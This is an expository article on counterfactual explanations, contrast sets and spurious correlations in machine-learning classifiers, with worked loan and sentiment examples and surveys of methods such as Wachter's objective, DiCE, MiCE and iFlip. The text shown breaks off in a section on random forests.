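# Counterfactual Explanations and Contrast Sets: What They Reveal About a Model's Decision Boundary and Whether They Reduce Reliance on Spurious Cues

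## What is a counterfactual example, and what is a decision boundary?

A counterfactual example is a slightly changed copy of an input that has a different answer from the original. For example, replacing a word or two in a favourable film review can make it unfavourable. If the edit changes a model's output, the example helps explain why the model gave its original output, and researchers call it a counterfactual explanation. Researchers can also use examples in which the edit changes the correct answer, either to test a model or to add to its training data.

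Both uses respond to the same weakness. Models often rely on cues that merely happen to accompany the right answer, such as the grass behind a cow, and they fail when the cue and the answer no longer occur together. A pair of nearly identical inputs should show which differences affect a model's output, and training on many such pairs should teach it to respond to the right ones. The evidence on training is mixed, and some of the disagreement arises because people use "boundary" and "spurious" to mean different things.

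### The true boundary and the model's boundary

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a review "positive" or "negative". Textbooks usually draw a classifier's decision boundary as a line or surface with one class on each side. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define it instead as a partition of the input space into labels, meaning the set of all pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. For continuous inputs the two definitions are equivalent, because the partition and the surfaces between its regions each determine the other. The partition is easier to work with for text, because every sentence can have a label even though no word lies exactly halfway between "amazing" and "dreadful", where a surface could be drawn.

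The partition also gives a simple meaning to the boundary near one particular input. Choose an input x, a distance function d and a radius ε. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every input closer to x than ε, together with its label. If the labels are the correct ones, this is a piece of the true boundary, which is what Gardner and colleagues have in mind. If they are the labels that a model gives, it is a piece of the model's boundary. The model makes a mistake wherever the true label and its own label differ.

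Suppose every review has the form "This ___ was ___ from start to finish", with "romance" or "horror film" in the first gap and "amazing" or "dreadful" in the second. There are four possible reviews, and the true boundary puts the two with "amazing" on the positive side. Now suppose the training data contain only amazing romances and dreadful horror films, and the trained model adds up word scores of +2 for "amazing", −2 for "dreadful", +1 for "romance" and −3 for "horror film", counting a total above zero as positive. The amazing romance scores 3 and the dreadful horror film scores −5, so the model classifies every training example correctly, and it will do the same on any test from the same source.

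Let d be the number of gaps filled differently, and let ε be 2, so that one change counts as near and two changes do not. The true boundary around the amazing romance then has three members: the review itself (positive), the amazing horror film (positive) and the dreadful romance (negative). The model gives them scores of 3, −1 and −1, so it is wrong about the amazing horror film. A test drawn from the original source would not reveal this error, because that source has no amazing horror films.

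Real training sets leave the same freedom on a far larger scale. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Gardner and colleagues call the missing regions systematic gaps. Filling all of them is hopeless, so they propose filling in the neighbourhood of individual test examples. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of points from the local true boundary around x, usually with a different label from x. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly.

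There is no agreed distance function for real text, and Gardner and colleagues leave both the measuring and the sampling to experts' judgement. One of their edits changes a review's claim that a director's efforts "add up to so very little" to say that they "come to fruition". It also changes the premise from promising to perfect and the gags from copious to hilarious. The edit changes much more than one word, so the result is "near" the original only in the sense that a person who knows the task would call it near.

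### Four edits to one review

The amazing romance has a positive true label, and the toy model's output for it is also positive. An edit to it could change the true label, the model's output, both, or neither.

| | The model's output changes | The model's output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The true label changes | "This romance was *dreadful* from start to finish." (score −1) A contrast-set example that the model gets right, and also a counterfactual explanation | "This romance was *supposed to be* amazing from start to finish." (score 3) A contrast-set example that the model gets wrong |
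| The true label stays the same | "This *horror film* was amazing from start to finish." (score −1) An adversarial example, and also a counterfactual explanation | "This romance was amazing from *beginning to end*." (score 3) A harmless label-preserving edit |

The edit with "supposed to be" follows a pattern from real data. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. One of the eight common patterns in the workers' edits was recasting a fact as something hoped for. The toy model has no score for "supposed", so its total does not change.

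A contrast-set example can sit anywhere in the top row, where the true label changes. Its writer aims only to change the true label and doesn't consult a model, and the test is whether the model's output changes to match. A counterfactual explanation can sit anywhere in the left-hand column, because the model's output has to change but the true label may or may not. An adversarial example is an input changed so that the model's output flips although the true label does not, so it sits only in the bottom left cell. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets, which fits the table, where the two never share a cell. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides tests in a similar way. A sensitivity test applies what should be the smallest change that flips the true label, and an invariance test applies a change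 with no causal bearing on the label.

The overlap in the bottom left cell has caused some confusion, because the same search procedure can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is semantic, and that good explanations of deep networks will need some way to interpret what the hidden layers represent. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks there are also formal differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual explanation need not be. An explanation should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be farther away.

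Freiesleben gives the example of a loan applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm. She might learn that the algorithm would have accepted her if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual explanation she can act on. She might also get the loan by declaring two more pets than she has, an adversarial change that fools the system without affecting her creditworthiness. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, the two also differ in aim, because adversarial work on images looks for changes that people cannot perceive and often pushes far past the decision boundary to get a confident error. A counterfactual explanation would be of little use to the loan applicant if nobody could perceive the change it described.

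Freiesleben's position seems better because it allows a single edit to be both an attack and an explanation. The "horror film" edit is an attack if someone uses it to get a review past a filter. To a developer, it is a valuable explanation because it exposes a fault. The "dreadful" edit explains the same output equally accurately but exposes no fault.

The table assumes that the model classified the original correctly. If it didn't, an edit that changes the model's output but not the true label could correct the model's error, and such an edit would not be called an adversarial example. The table also leaves out a case that arises with more than two classes, where the true label and the model's output both change but still disagree. In natural language inference, for example, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. An edit might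 change the true label from "follows" to "neither" while the model's output changes from "follows" to "contradicts".

### What makes a cue spurious

The "horror film" edit exposes a fault only if genre ought not to count, yet genre predicts sentiment perfectly in the toy training data. Kaushik and colleagues observe that the standard tools of statistical learning favour whatever predicts the label and do not distinguish spurious associations from others. They draw the distinction causally. An association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, rather than from a direct or indirect causal path between them. One can test for this by changing the feature and checking whether the label changes too. The seagull is still a seagull when it is moved off the beach, and the review is still favourable when the romance becomes a horror film.

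This is close to the ordinary statistical meaning of "spurious", which covers any non-causal correlation, whether it arises by chance or through a third variable. A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Darkening the sky would not change the tide, but someone could still predict the tide fairly well from the moonlight.

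Perhaps for that reason, machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. Bell and Wang coded a first sample of 65 papers and found that very few used one. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm. These criteria often agree. For example, one model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital, and this correlation is spurious by all four criteria. But the definitions can also disagree. Moonlight has no causal effect on the tide, yet the correlation between them generalises.

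Causation and generalisation both matter for testing and training. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A robust feature has the same relation to the label even when the data come from a different source.

A stricter view exists, and Gardner is one of its authors too. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in language-understanding tasks every simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no feature on its own carries any information about the label. With two classes this means

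p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where a feature can be the presence of a particular word. Their test case is "amazing". Film reviews with that word in them are more often favourable than not. But a competent speaker knows that the word also turns up under negation, in metaphor and in sarcasm, and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view the correlation reflects how people happen to write reviews and has little to do with how language expresses sentiment. They grant that a developer who only wants accurate labels would do well to exploit it. For someone who wants a machine that understands language, it is a distraction to remove.

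The two accounts differ on "amazing". Under the causal account, the word is a legitimate feature because replacing it with "dreadful" changes the true label, whereas under the competency account, the word on its own is as spurious as the genre. The toy model has both problems. Its score for "horror film" causes the error in the bottom left of the table, which is the kind the causal account concerns. The error in the top right, on the romance that was supposed to be amazing, occurs because the model scores "amazing" the same way regardless of the words around it. The competency account covers this second problem, which is easy to miss under the causal account.

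In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews to work out how the two accounts relate. Suppose the grammar pairs pizza with praise and sushi with complaint more often than chance, each with probability (1 + α)/4, and gives each of the opposite pairings probability (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza reviews that are favourable is then (1 + α)/2, or 80 per cent if α is 0.6. Yet swapping pizza for sushi in any single review would not change its sentiment. The word is informative about sentiment but has no causal effect on it, which makes this a classic spurious correlation under both accounts.

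A word can also carry no information about the label by itself and still change the label when it is edited. Suppose half of the favourable reviews use a plain positive phrase ("was delicious") and half use a negated negative one ("wasn't disappointing"), while the unfavourable reviews split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in both groups, but changing it to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment every time. In Eisenstein's grammar, the competency condition holds for all words only under this exact balance (α = 0), and the number of such constraints grows with the size of the grammar. Practically every real dataset will violate the condition, mostly in ways that should not be called bias.

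A cue must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone is not enough. Eisenstein recommends targeting cues that correlate with the label but could change without changing it. Identifying them takes knowledge of the task, which no dataset statistic can replace. This advice is more useful for predicting which cues will fail in other populations, because it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

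Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, take a middle position using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" in natural language inference has high necessity and low sufficiency, because the label often depends on it but also depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency. They admit that this arguably makes every feature somewhat spurious, which is nearly the competency view. But they add that a model should respond to "not" in combination with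 the rest of the sentence. "Amazing" seems to be closer to "not" in this respect than to the director's name.

This distinction affects how models are tested. Swapping a name tests whether a model ignores it. Testing whether a model relies too heavily on a necessary cue requires keeping the cue and changing the words around it, and those words also affect the result. Joshi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large on MNLI, an inference dataset in which the second sentence tends to follow from the first when the two share many words. When the sentences shared many words but the second did not follow, the model was right on 93.6 per cent of pairs from MNLI and 56.2 per cent of pairs from HANS, another inference dataset. The HANS pairs require knowledge of grammar that MNLI rarely tests, so the lower figure reflects more than reliance on overlap.

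### Where the idea comes from

Linguists used pairs of this type long before computer scientists did. To show that two sounds are separate units of a language, a phonologist looks for a minimal pair, two words that differ in meaning and in only one sound, like "sip" and "zip" in English. The difference in meaning must come from that sound. Gardner and colleagues present their contrast sets as a continuation of this practice, using a set of variants instead of a pair.

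The best-known forerunner in artificial intelligence is a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators. Hector Levesque later proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any clue that the two sentences share points to the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the most recent noun will therefore be right half the time.

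*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that when the challenge ran as a contest in 2016, the best of four entrants scored 58 per cent in the first round. By 2019, systems built on large language models scored above 90 per cent, and Kocijan and colleagues, including some of the challenge's organisers, concluded that solving the schemas is no proxy for commonsense reasoning. Part of the problem, present from the start, was that a twin sentence cancels the clues the pair shares but not those introduced by the changed word. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could link them without understanding anything, and Levesque's rules had to exclude such pairs by hand. Any edited pair, including one in a contrast set, can have the same problem.

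Counterfactual explanations have their roots in philosophy. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben credits Wachter and colleagues with applying this idea to algorithmic decisions in 2017, replacing the closest world with the nearest input that has a different output. Lewis admitted that the vague notion of closeness was the theory's weak spot, and counterfactual explanations have the same weakness in the choice of the distance function d.

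The other half of the idea comes from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, who argued that a why-question usually contains a contrast. In *Making a Difference*, he discusses a famine in India. The drought explains why there is a famine this year and not in other years, but not why there is a famine in India and not in another country with the same drought. The government's failure to stock food might explain that. On Lipton's model, explaining a contrast means finding a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative, which he calls the foil. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in everything but one possible cause.

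Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, brought to computer scientists the point that people usually ask why P happened instead of some Q they had expected, not just why P happened. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. Miller also warns that "counterfactual" has two senses in this literature. It can refer to the outcome that did not occur, which Lipton calls the foil, or to the imagined absence of a cause. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier involves both, since the other label is the foil and the edited input is the imagined change in the causes.

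Lipton remarks that we would ideally compare a case with itself in a nearby world where things went differently, but that we use a second, similar case because nobody can observe such worlds. Anyone with access to a classifier can make the ideal comparison by running it again on the same review with one word changed.

Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes an ongoing debate between philosophers who hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and those who hold that none genuinely is. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without any special apparatus. The dispute matters little for classifiers, because they always output one label from a fixed list, so another label can always serve as the foil. With two classes there is only one possible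 foil, but with ten the person asking has to say which label they expected, and the explanation will depend on their answer.

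## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

The person asking for a counterfactual explanation first says which label they expected. Computing the explanation then means searching for the nearest input to which the model gives that label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem, and many later methods add terms or constraints to it. They were partly motivated by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. A counterfactual can provide some of that information without explaining the model's inner workings. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a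 person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, but that handing over the algorithm would not be sufficient.

### The objective and the search

Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Given an input x, the task is to find the x′ that solves

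min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate x′, and y′ is the score the person wanted. The squared term is zero when the two scores are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. The second term is the candidate's distance from the original input, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance. Maximizing over λ rules out any candidate whose score differs from y′, because a large enough λ makes its total as large as you like. The solution is therefore the closest candidate whose score equals y′.

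A computer cannot use an infinite λ, so the search raises λ in rounds. It starts from a random x′, and an optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks adjusts x′ to lower the total. If the score is still too far from y′ when the total stops falling, the search increases λ and runs the optimiser again. This can end in a local minimum, where every small step raises the total even though a lower total exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. Despite the title of their paper, whoever runs this search needs the model's gradients, the rates at which its score changes with each feature. Only the person who receives the explanation doesn't need access to the model.

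### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model has two features, a and b, and approves an applicant if 3a + 4b − 25 is above zero. An applicant at (2, 3) scores 6 + 12 − 25 = −7, so the model rejects the application. We set the target score to 0, which puts the counterfactual x′ on the decision boundary, where any increase in the score brings approval.

If d is straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction (3, 4). A step of t times (3, 4) raises the score by 9t + 16t = 25t. The applicant needs 7 more points, so t = 0.28 and the nearest boundary point is (2 + 0.84, 3 + 1.12) = (2.84, 4.12), at a distance of 1.4. In the resulting explanation, the applicant raises both features.

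Now let d be the sum of the absolute changes in a and b. Raising a by one unit adds 3 points to the score and raising b by one unit adds 4, so d is smallest when only b changes. b must rise by 7/4 = 1.75 units, which leads to (2, 4.75). The straight-line answer has a larger d, 0.84 + 1.12 = 1.96. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the explanation no longer includes a change in a.

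In the same case, when λ is below 1/56, the penalty for missing the target score is so small that the best candidate is the applicant's own data, unchanged. At λ = 0.1, the search settles at b = 4.44, with a score of −1.25. At λ = 1, it settles at b = 4.72, with a score of −0.125. Each further tenfold increase in λ divides the shortfall by ten.

Units matter as well, because a change of one means something different for a salary in euros and for a number of outstanding loans. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies:

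d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. If a has twice the MAD of b, changes in a cost half as much as equal changes in b. A unit of cost then buys 6 points through a and 4 through b, and the answer jumps to (4.33, 3), which leaves b alone.

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school entrance exam. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 had an above-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades span a much narrower range than exam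 scores, so even an extreme change in the grade average added little to the distance. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The MAD-weighted distance left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

The network's input for race is 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original input. For both black students in their sample, the explanation combined a higher exam score with a change of race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's prediction for them depended on race.

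### Further requirements

The nearest input with the desired label can still be a poor explanation. It may differ from the original in too many features, describe a person who could not exist, or require changes nobody can make. Each fault requires a separate addition to the search.

**Sparsity** means changing few features. Minimising summed absolute distance tends to produce sparse answers because every unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, so it is best to change only the features that have most effect. Squared distance adds very little for the first small change to each feature and therefore spreads the changes out. Neither counts the changed features directly, because a count is non-convex and hard to minimise. DiCE, the method in Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), instead enforces sparsity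 after the search. It returns numerical features with small changes to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the model still gives the new label. This removes unnecessary changes but cannot replace two small necessary changes with one larger one: at (2.84, 4.12), putting a back to 2 drops the score to −2.52.

**Plausibility** means that x′ resembles real data. Wachter and colleagues took a simple step in this direction in a second experiment, on diabetes risk, by keeping every feature within the range in the training data. But each value can be ordinary while the combination is strange. Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, give the example of an explanation that raises someone's education without adjusting their age. They change the distance function so that it takes account of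 which features vary together. In its simplest form this is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the examples with the original label. Suppose a and b in the loan example each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The nearest boundary point is then (2.98, 4.01), at a distance of 1.05, while raising b alone to 4.75 covers a distance of 2.92. Because b seldom rises without a, the one-feature explanation describes an unusual applicant, and plausibility works directly against sparsity. Liao and colleagues also require the new label to survive every small deviation from x′, since a point exactly on the boundary is easily undone by a slip in carrying out the advice.

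Whether the search should respect such correlations depends on the use. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent, partly because explanations can help people check their records for mistakes. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income, only the income is wrong, so the other features should stay the same when it changes. Plausibility matters more for images. The tiny changes that fool image classifiers seem to produce images just outside the space of real ones, which is one reason later work on images relies on image generators.

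**Feasibility** concerns what the person can do, and correlations in the data are a poor guide to that. DiCE lets the user set a permitted range for a feature or list the features that may change. If b in the loan example cannot go above 4, the smallest summed absolute change comes from raising b to 4, which gains 4 points, and a to 3, which gains the other 3. If b cannot change, the answer is (4.33, 3). If neither feature can change, no counterfactual exists.

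Without such limits, the results can be useless as advice. An income model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education earned $50,000 a year or less. One of DiCE's four suggestions for her was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues propose a filter that discards suggestions that break known causal rules, such as one that pairs a higher degree with a lower age. The filter only removes suggestions and does not search for new ones, so it may leave the user with none.

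**Diversity** addresses the fact that nobody else knows which changes a given applicant would find easiest. DiCE searches for k answers c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The first term replaces Wachter's squared error with a hinge loss, a penalty that falls to zero once the model's raw score clears the threshold for the desired class by a set margin, because pushing for the highest possible confidence would require needlessly large changes. The second term is the average distance between the counterfactuals and the original input. The third term uses the determinant of K to measure how different the counterfactuals are from one another. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − s², where s = 1/(1 + the distance between them), so it rises from 0 when they are identical toward 1 as they move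 apart.

The loan example shows the effect with k = 2, summed absolute distance and the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. The first term is the same for every point on the boundary, so only the other two matter. Offering (2, 4.75) twice gives a total of 0.875. Pairing it with (2.84, 4.12) gives 0.09, and pairing it with (4.33, 3) gives 0.06. The last pair has the lowest total, even though (4.33, 3) is the farthest of the three points from the applicant, because it gives the applicant a choice between raising a and raising b.

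Wachter and colleagues suggested running the search from different random starts to get several answers. Mothilal and colleagues compared this method with DiCE on 500 test inputs from each of four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid and distinct, however many they requested. When they requested ten on the bail data, most of the answers from random starts were duplicates or failed to change the label. DiCE's answers were also farther from the original input, as expected from a search that rewards spread-out answers.

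### Requirements that exclude one another

A designer can balance diversity against closeness by adjusting λ₁ and λ₂, but other conflicts can't be resolved by compromise. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine requirements as axioms and identify seven combinations of them that they prove no method can satisfy if it has to handle every classifier and every input.

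One of these combinations, *Success*, *Novelty* and *Strong Validity*, bears directly on searches like Wachter's. No method can satisfy all three. *Success* requires at least one explanation for every input. *Novelty* requires the explanation to list only values that the input does not already have. *Strong Validity* requires the listed values to guarantee a different label whatever values the other features take.

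A small classifier from Amgoud and Cooper's appendix shows why. It has two yes/no features, and its label is in effect the number of yeses, which can be zero, one or two. The input (yes, no) has the label "one". The only new values available are "no" for the first feature and "yes" for the second. But the input (no, yes) contains both, and its label is also "one". So no list of one or two new values can guarantee a different label.

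A weaker guarantee, *Weak Validity*, requires only that the label changes when the listed values are put into this particular input and everything else stays the same. Changing the first feature to "no" meets this requirement because the count drops from one to none. Amgoud and Cooper show that the existing distance-based methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, all give explanations of this type. Such an explanation may not hold for other inputs. In the loan example, raising b to 4.75 gets approval for an applicant whose a is 2, but an applicant whose a is 1 would score −3 with the same b.

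For the counting classifier, no method can also both give the same explanation to every input with the same label and list only values that differ from the input's own. The inputs (yes, no) and (no, yes) share a label, but every value that would be new to one is already in the other.

An explanation can instead name the existing values that are responsible for the output, as in "if it had not been hot, the answer would have been different". Amgoud and Cooper call this condition *Feasibility*, though the term does not refer here to what a person can do. Feasibility conflicts with Success if the explanation must also guarantee a new label whatever replaces those values. In their main example, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. It still picks the cinema if the day is mild,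 if the friend likes climbing, or if the day is mild and the friend likes skiing. Changing the temperature, the activity, or both therefore does not guarantee a different outing.

All seven impossible combinations include Success, so these conflicts arise only for a method that must always return an explanation. A designer who wants stronger guarantees could return a strongly valid explanation where one exists and tell the user when none exists. Amgoud and Cooper treat sparsity, plausibility and diversity separately, as ways to choose among the explanations that the axioms allow. They do the same with actionability, their term for restricting the search to features that a person can change. They note that this restriction can violate Success, as it does for the loan applicant who can change neither a nor b.

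Finding a closest counterfactual can also be slow. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the problem is NP-hard when the classifier can be any Boolean formula, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For some simpler models, such as decision trees, certain questions of this type can be answered quickly. A gradient search on a neural network is quick because it doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one.

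### Searching over text

Gradient descent changes the input a little at a time, but a sentence has no equivalent of raising b by 0.01. A search over text has to replace whole words, and the number of possible replacements grows very quickly with the length of the edit. The search also has to produce readable sentences, because a classifier's reaction to gibberish may reveal little about how it treats ordinary text.

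In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) used a second model, an editor built on the language model T5, to rewrite the text. To train the editor, they used the classifier's gradients to find the words in a text that most influence the output. They then blanked out 20 to 55 per cent of the text, starting with those words, put the text's label in front, and trained the editor to fill in the blanks. This taught the editor which wording goes with which label.

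To explain a new output, the method blanks out the influential words again but puts the other label in front. The editor fills the gaps in 15 ways, and the classifier scores each result. A binary search then adjusts the share of blanked-out words to find a small one that still changes the label. If no edit has changed the label, the three best candidates go into another round, for at most three rounds. Blanking out more words makes success more likely but the edit longer, so the share plays a similar role to λ in Wachter's search.

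One MiCE example comes from a reading-comprehension test. Ann learns from a letter that her hosts will meet her and her children "at the train station", and the model answers that the family will travel by train. To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", MiCE changes the meeting place to "your home on foot". It also changes the hosts' small town to a small house, which seems irrelevant to the question, so even a successful edit can include changes that don't help explain the model's answer.

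MiCE changed the label of all 5,000 film reviews in a test, editing 17 per cent of the words on average. On the reading test it succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time and changed 33 per cent of the words. Choosing the blanks at random instead of by gradient raised the average edit to a film review to 26 per cent of the words. Leaving the labels out of both stages had a larger effect, raising the average to 37 per cent.

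*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice, a generator by Wu and colleagues from about the same time. A version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on existing counterfactual datasets, writes variants of a sentence without using the classifier. A filter then selects the variants that change the classifier's output most. This method needs no gradients, but it does need suitable training pairs, which do not exist for every task according to *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a rival method. *AutoCAD* (2022) objects that people still have to label what Polyjuice writes. This adds work for anyone producing training data, but it does not affect explanations, which need only the classifier's own label.

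Large language models have since made a specially trained editor unnecessary, because a user can ask one for a small edit that changes the label. These edits often fail to change it. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which has the language model revise failed edits. The language model writes an edit, and the classifier labels it. If the label is not the wanted one, the language model gets the edit back with feedback and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced the classifier most, or the language model's critique of its own edit.

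The table shows how often edits by OLMo2-7B, a fairly small open model, changed the label assigned by BERT, an older language model widely used for classification. The first row is FIZLE, an earlier method that makes a single attempt. The last two columns come from a natural language inference dataset and differ in which of the two sentences OLMo2-7B edited.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first sentence | Inference, second sentence |
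|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (FIZLE) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Retries without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Retries with randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Retries with the most influential words (by SHAP, a standard measure) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Retries with the classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Retries with a written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

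Most of the gain in this comparison seems to come from checking the label and trying again, although Wang and colleagues stress the value of feedback. Across their three writers, written critique was generally the most effective single kind of feedback. Feedback adds much only when the writer edits the first inference sentence, and in that case randomly chosen words helped more than the influential ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words. Stopping at the first success also matters, because in later rounds the writer sometimes undoes an edit that had worked.

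The loop checks the label but, unlike Wachter's objective, does not measure the distance between the original and the edit, so it relies on the language model to keep the edit small. With the much larger Llama 3.3 70B writing the edits, iFlip with a written critique changed the label of 90 per cent of news articles, against 42 per cent for a single attempt. The average similarity between original and edit, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, fell from 0.71 to 0.53. An edit that rewrites much of an article still shows a point on the other side of the model's boundary, but the reader cannot tell which of the many changes changed the label.

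## How much of the boundary does one counterfactual reveal?

A counterfactual explanation gives the reader one point on the far side of the model's boundary. How much more they can infer depends on what they already know about the boundary's shape. In the loan example, the model approves an applicant if 3a + 4b is above 25, and the nearest boundary point to the applicant at (2, 3), by straight-line distance, is (2.84, 4.12). A reader who knew that the boundary was a straight line could recover all of it from that answer, because the line must pass through (2.84, 4.12) at a right angle to the step from (2, 3). Without any knowledge of the shape, they would learn only that the boundary passes through that point. People who receive explanations usually have no such knowledge, but they may well reason as if they knew the boundary was straight.

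### What a reader infers

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank's model rejects her loan application, and the bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

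Her plan relies on more than the bank told her. She assumes monotonicity, meaning that going further in the same direction keeps the new answer, so she would still get the loan with a balance above $14,000 or a higher income. She also assumes that the advice is stable, so it will still work when she is two years older. She might tell a friend of similar age, salary and savings that another $10,000 would get him a loan too.

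All of this can fail with a random forest, a popular type of model for tabular data that trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Suppose a forest of three trees approves or rejects loan applicants by majority vote, using only their weekly working hours. One tree votes yes from 35 hours up and another from 48 hours up. The third votes yes below 38 hours, because the people with long hours in its sample happened to default.

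| Weekly hours | Tree 1 (at least 35) | Tree 2 (at least 48) | Tree 3 (below 38) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | no | yes | reject |
| 35 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 40 | yes | no | no | reject |
| 50 | yes | yes | no | approve |

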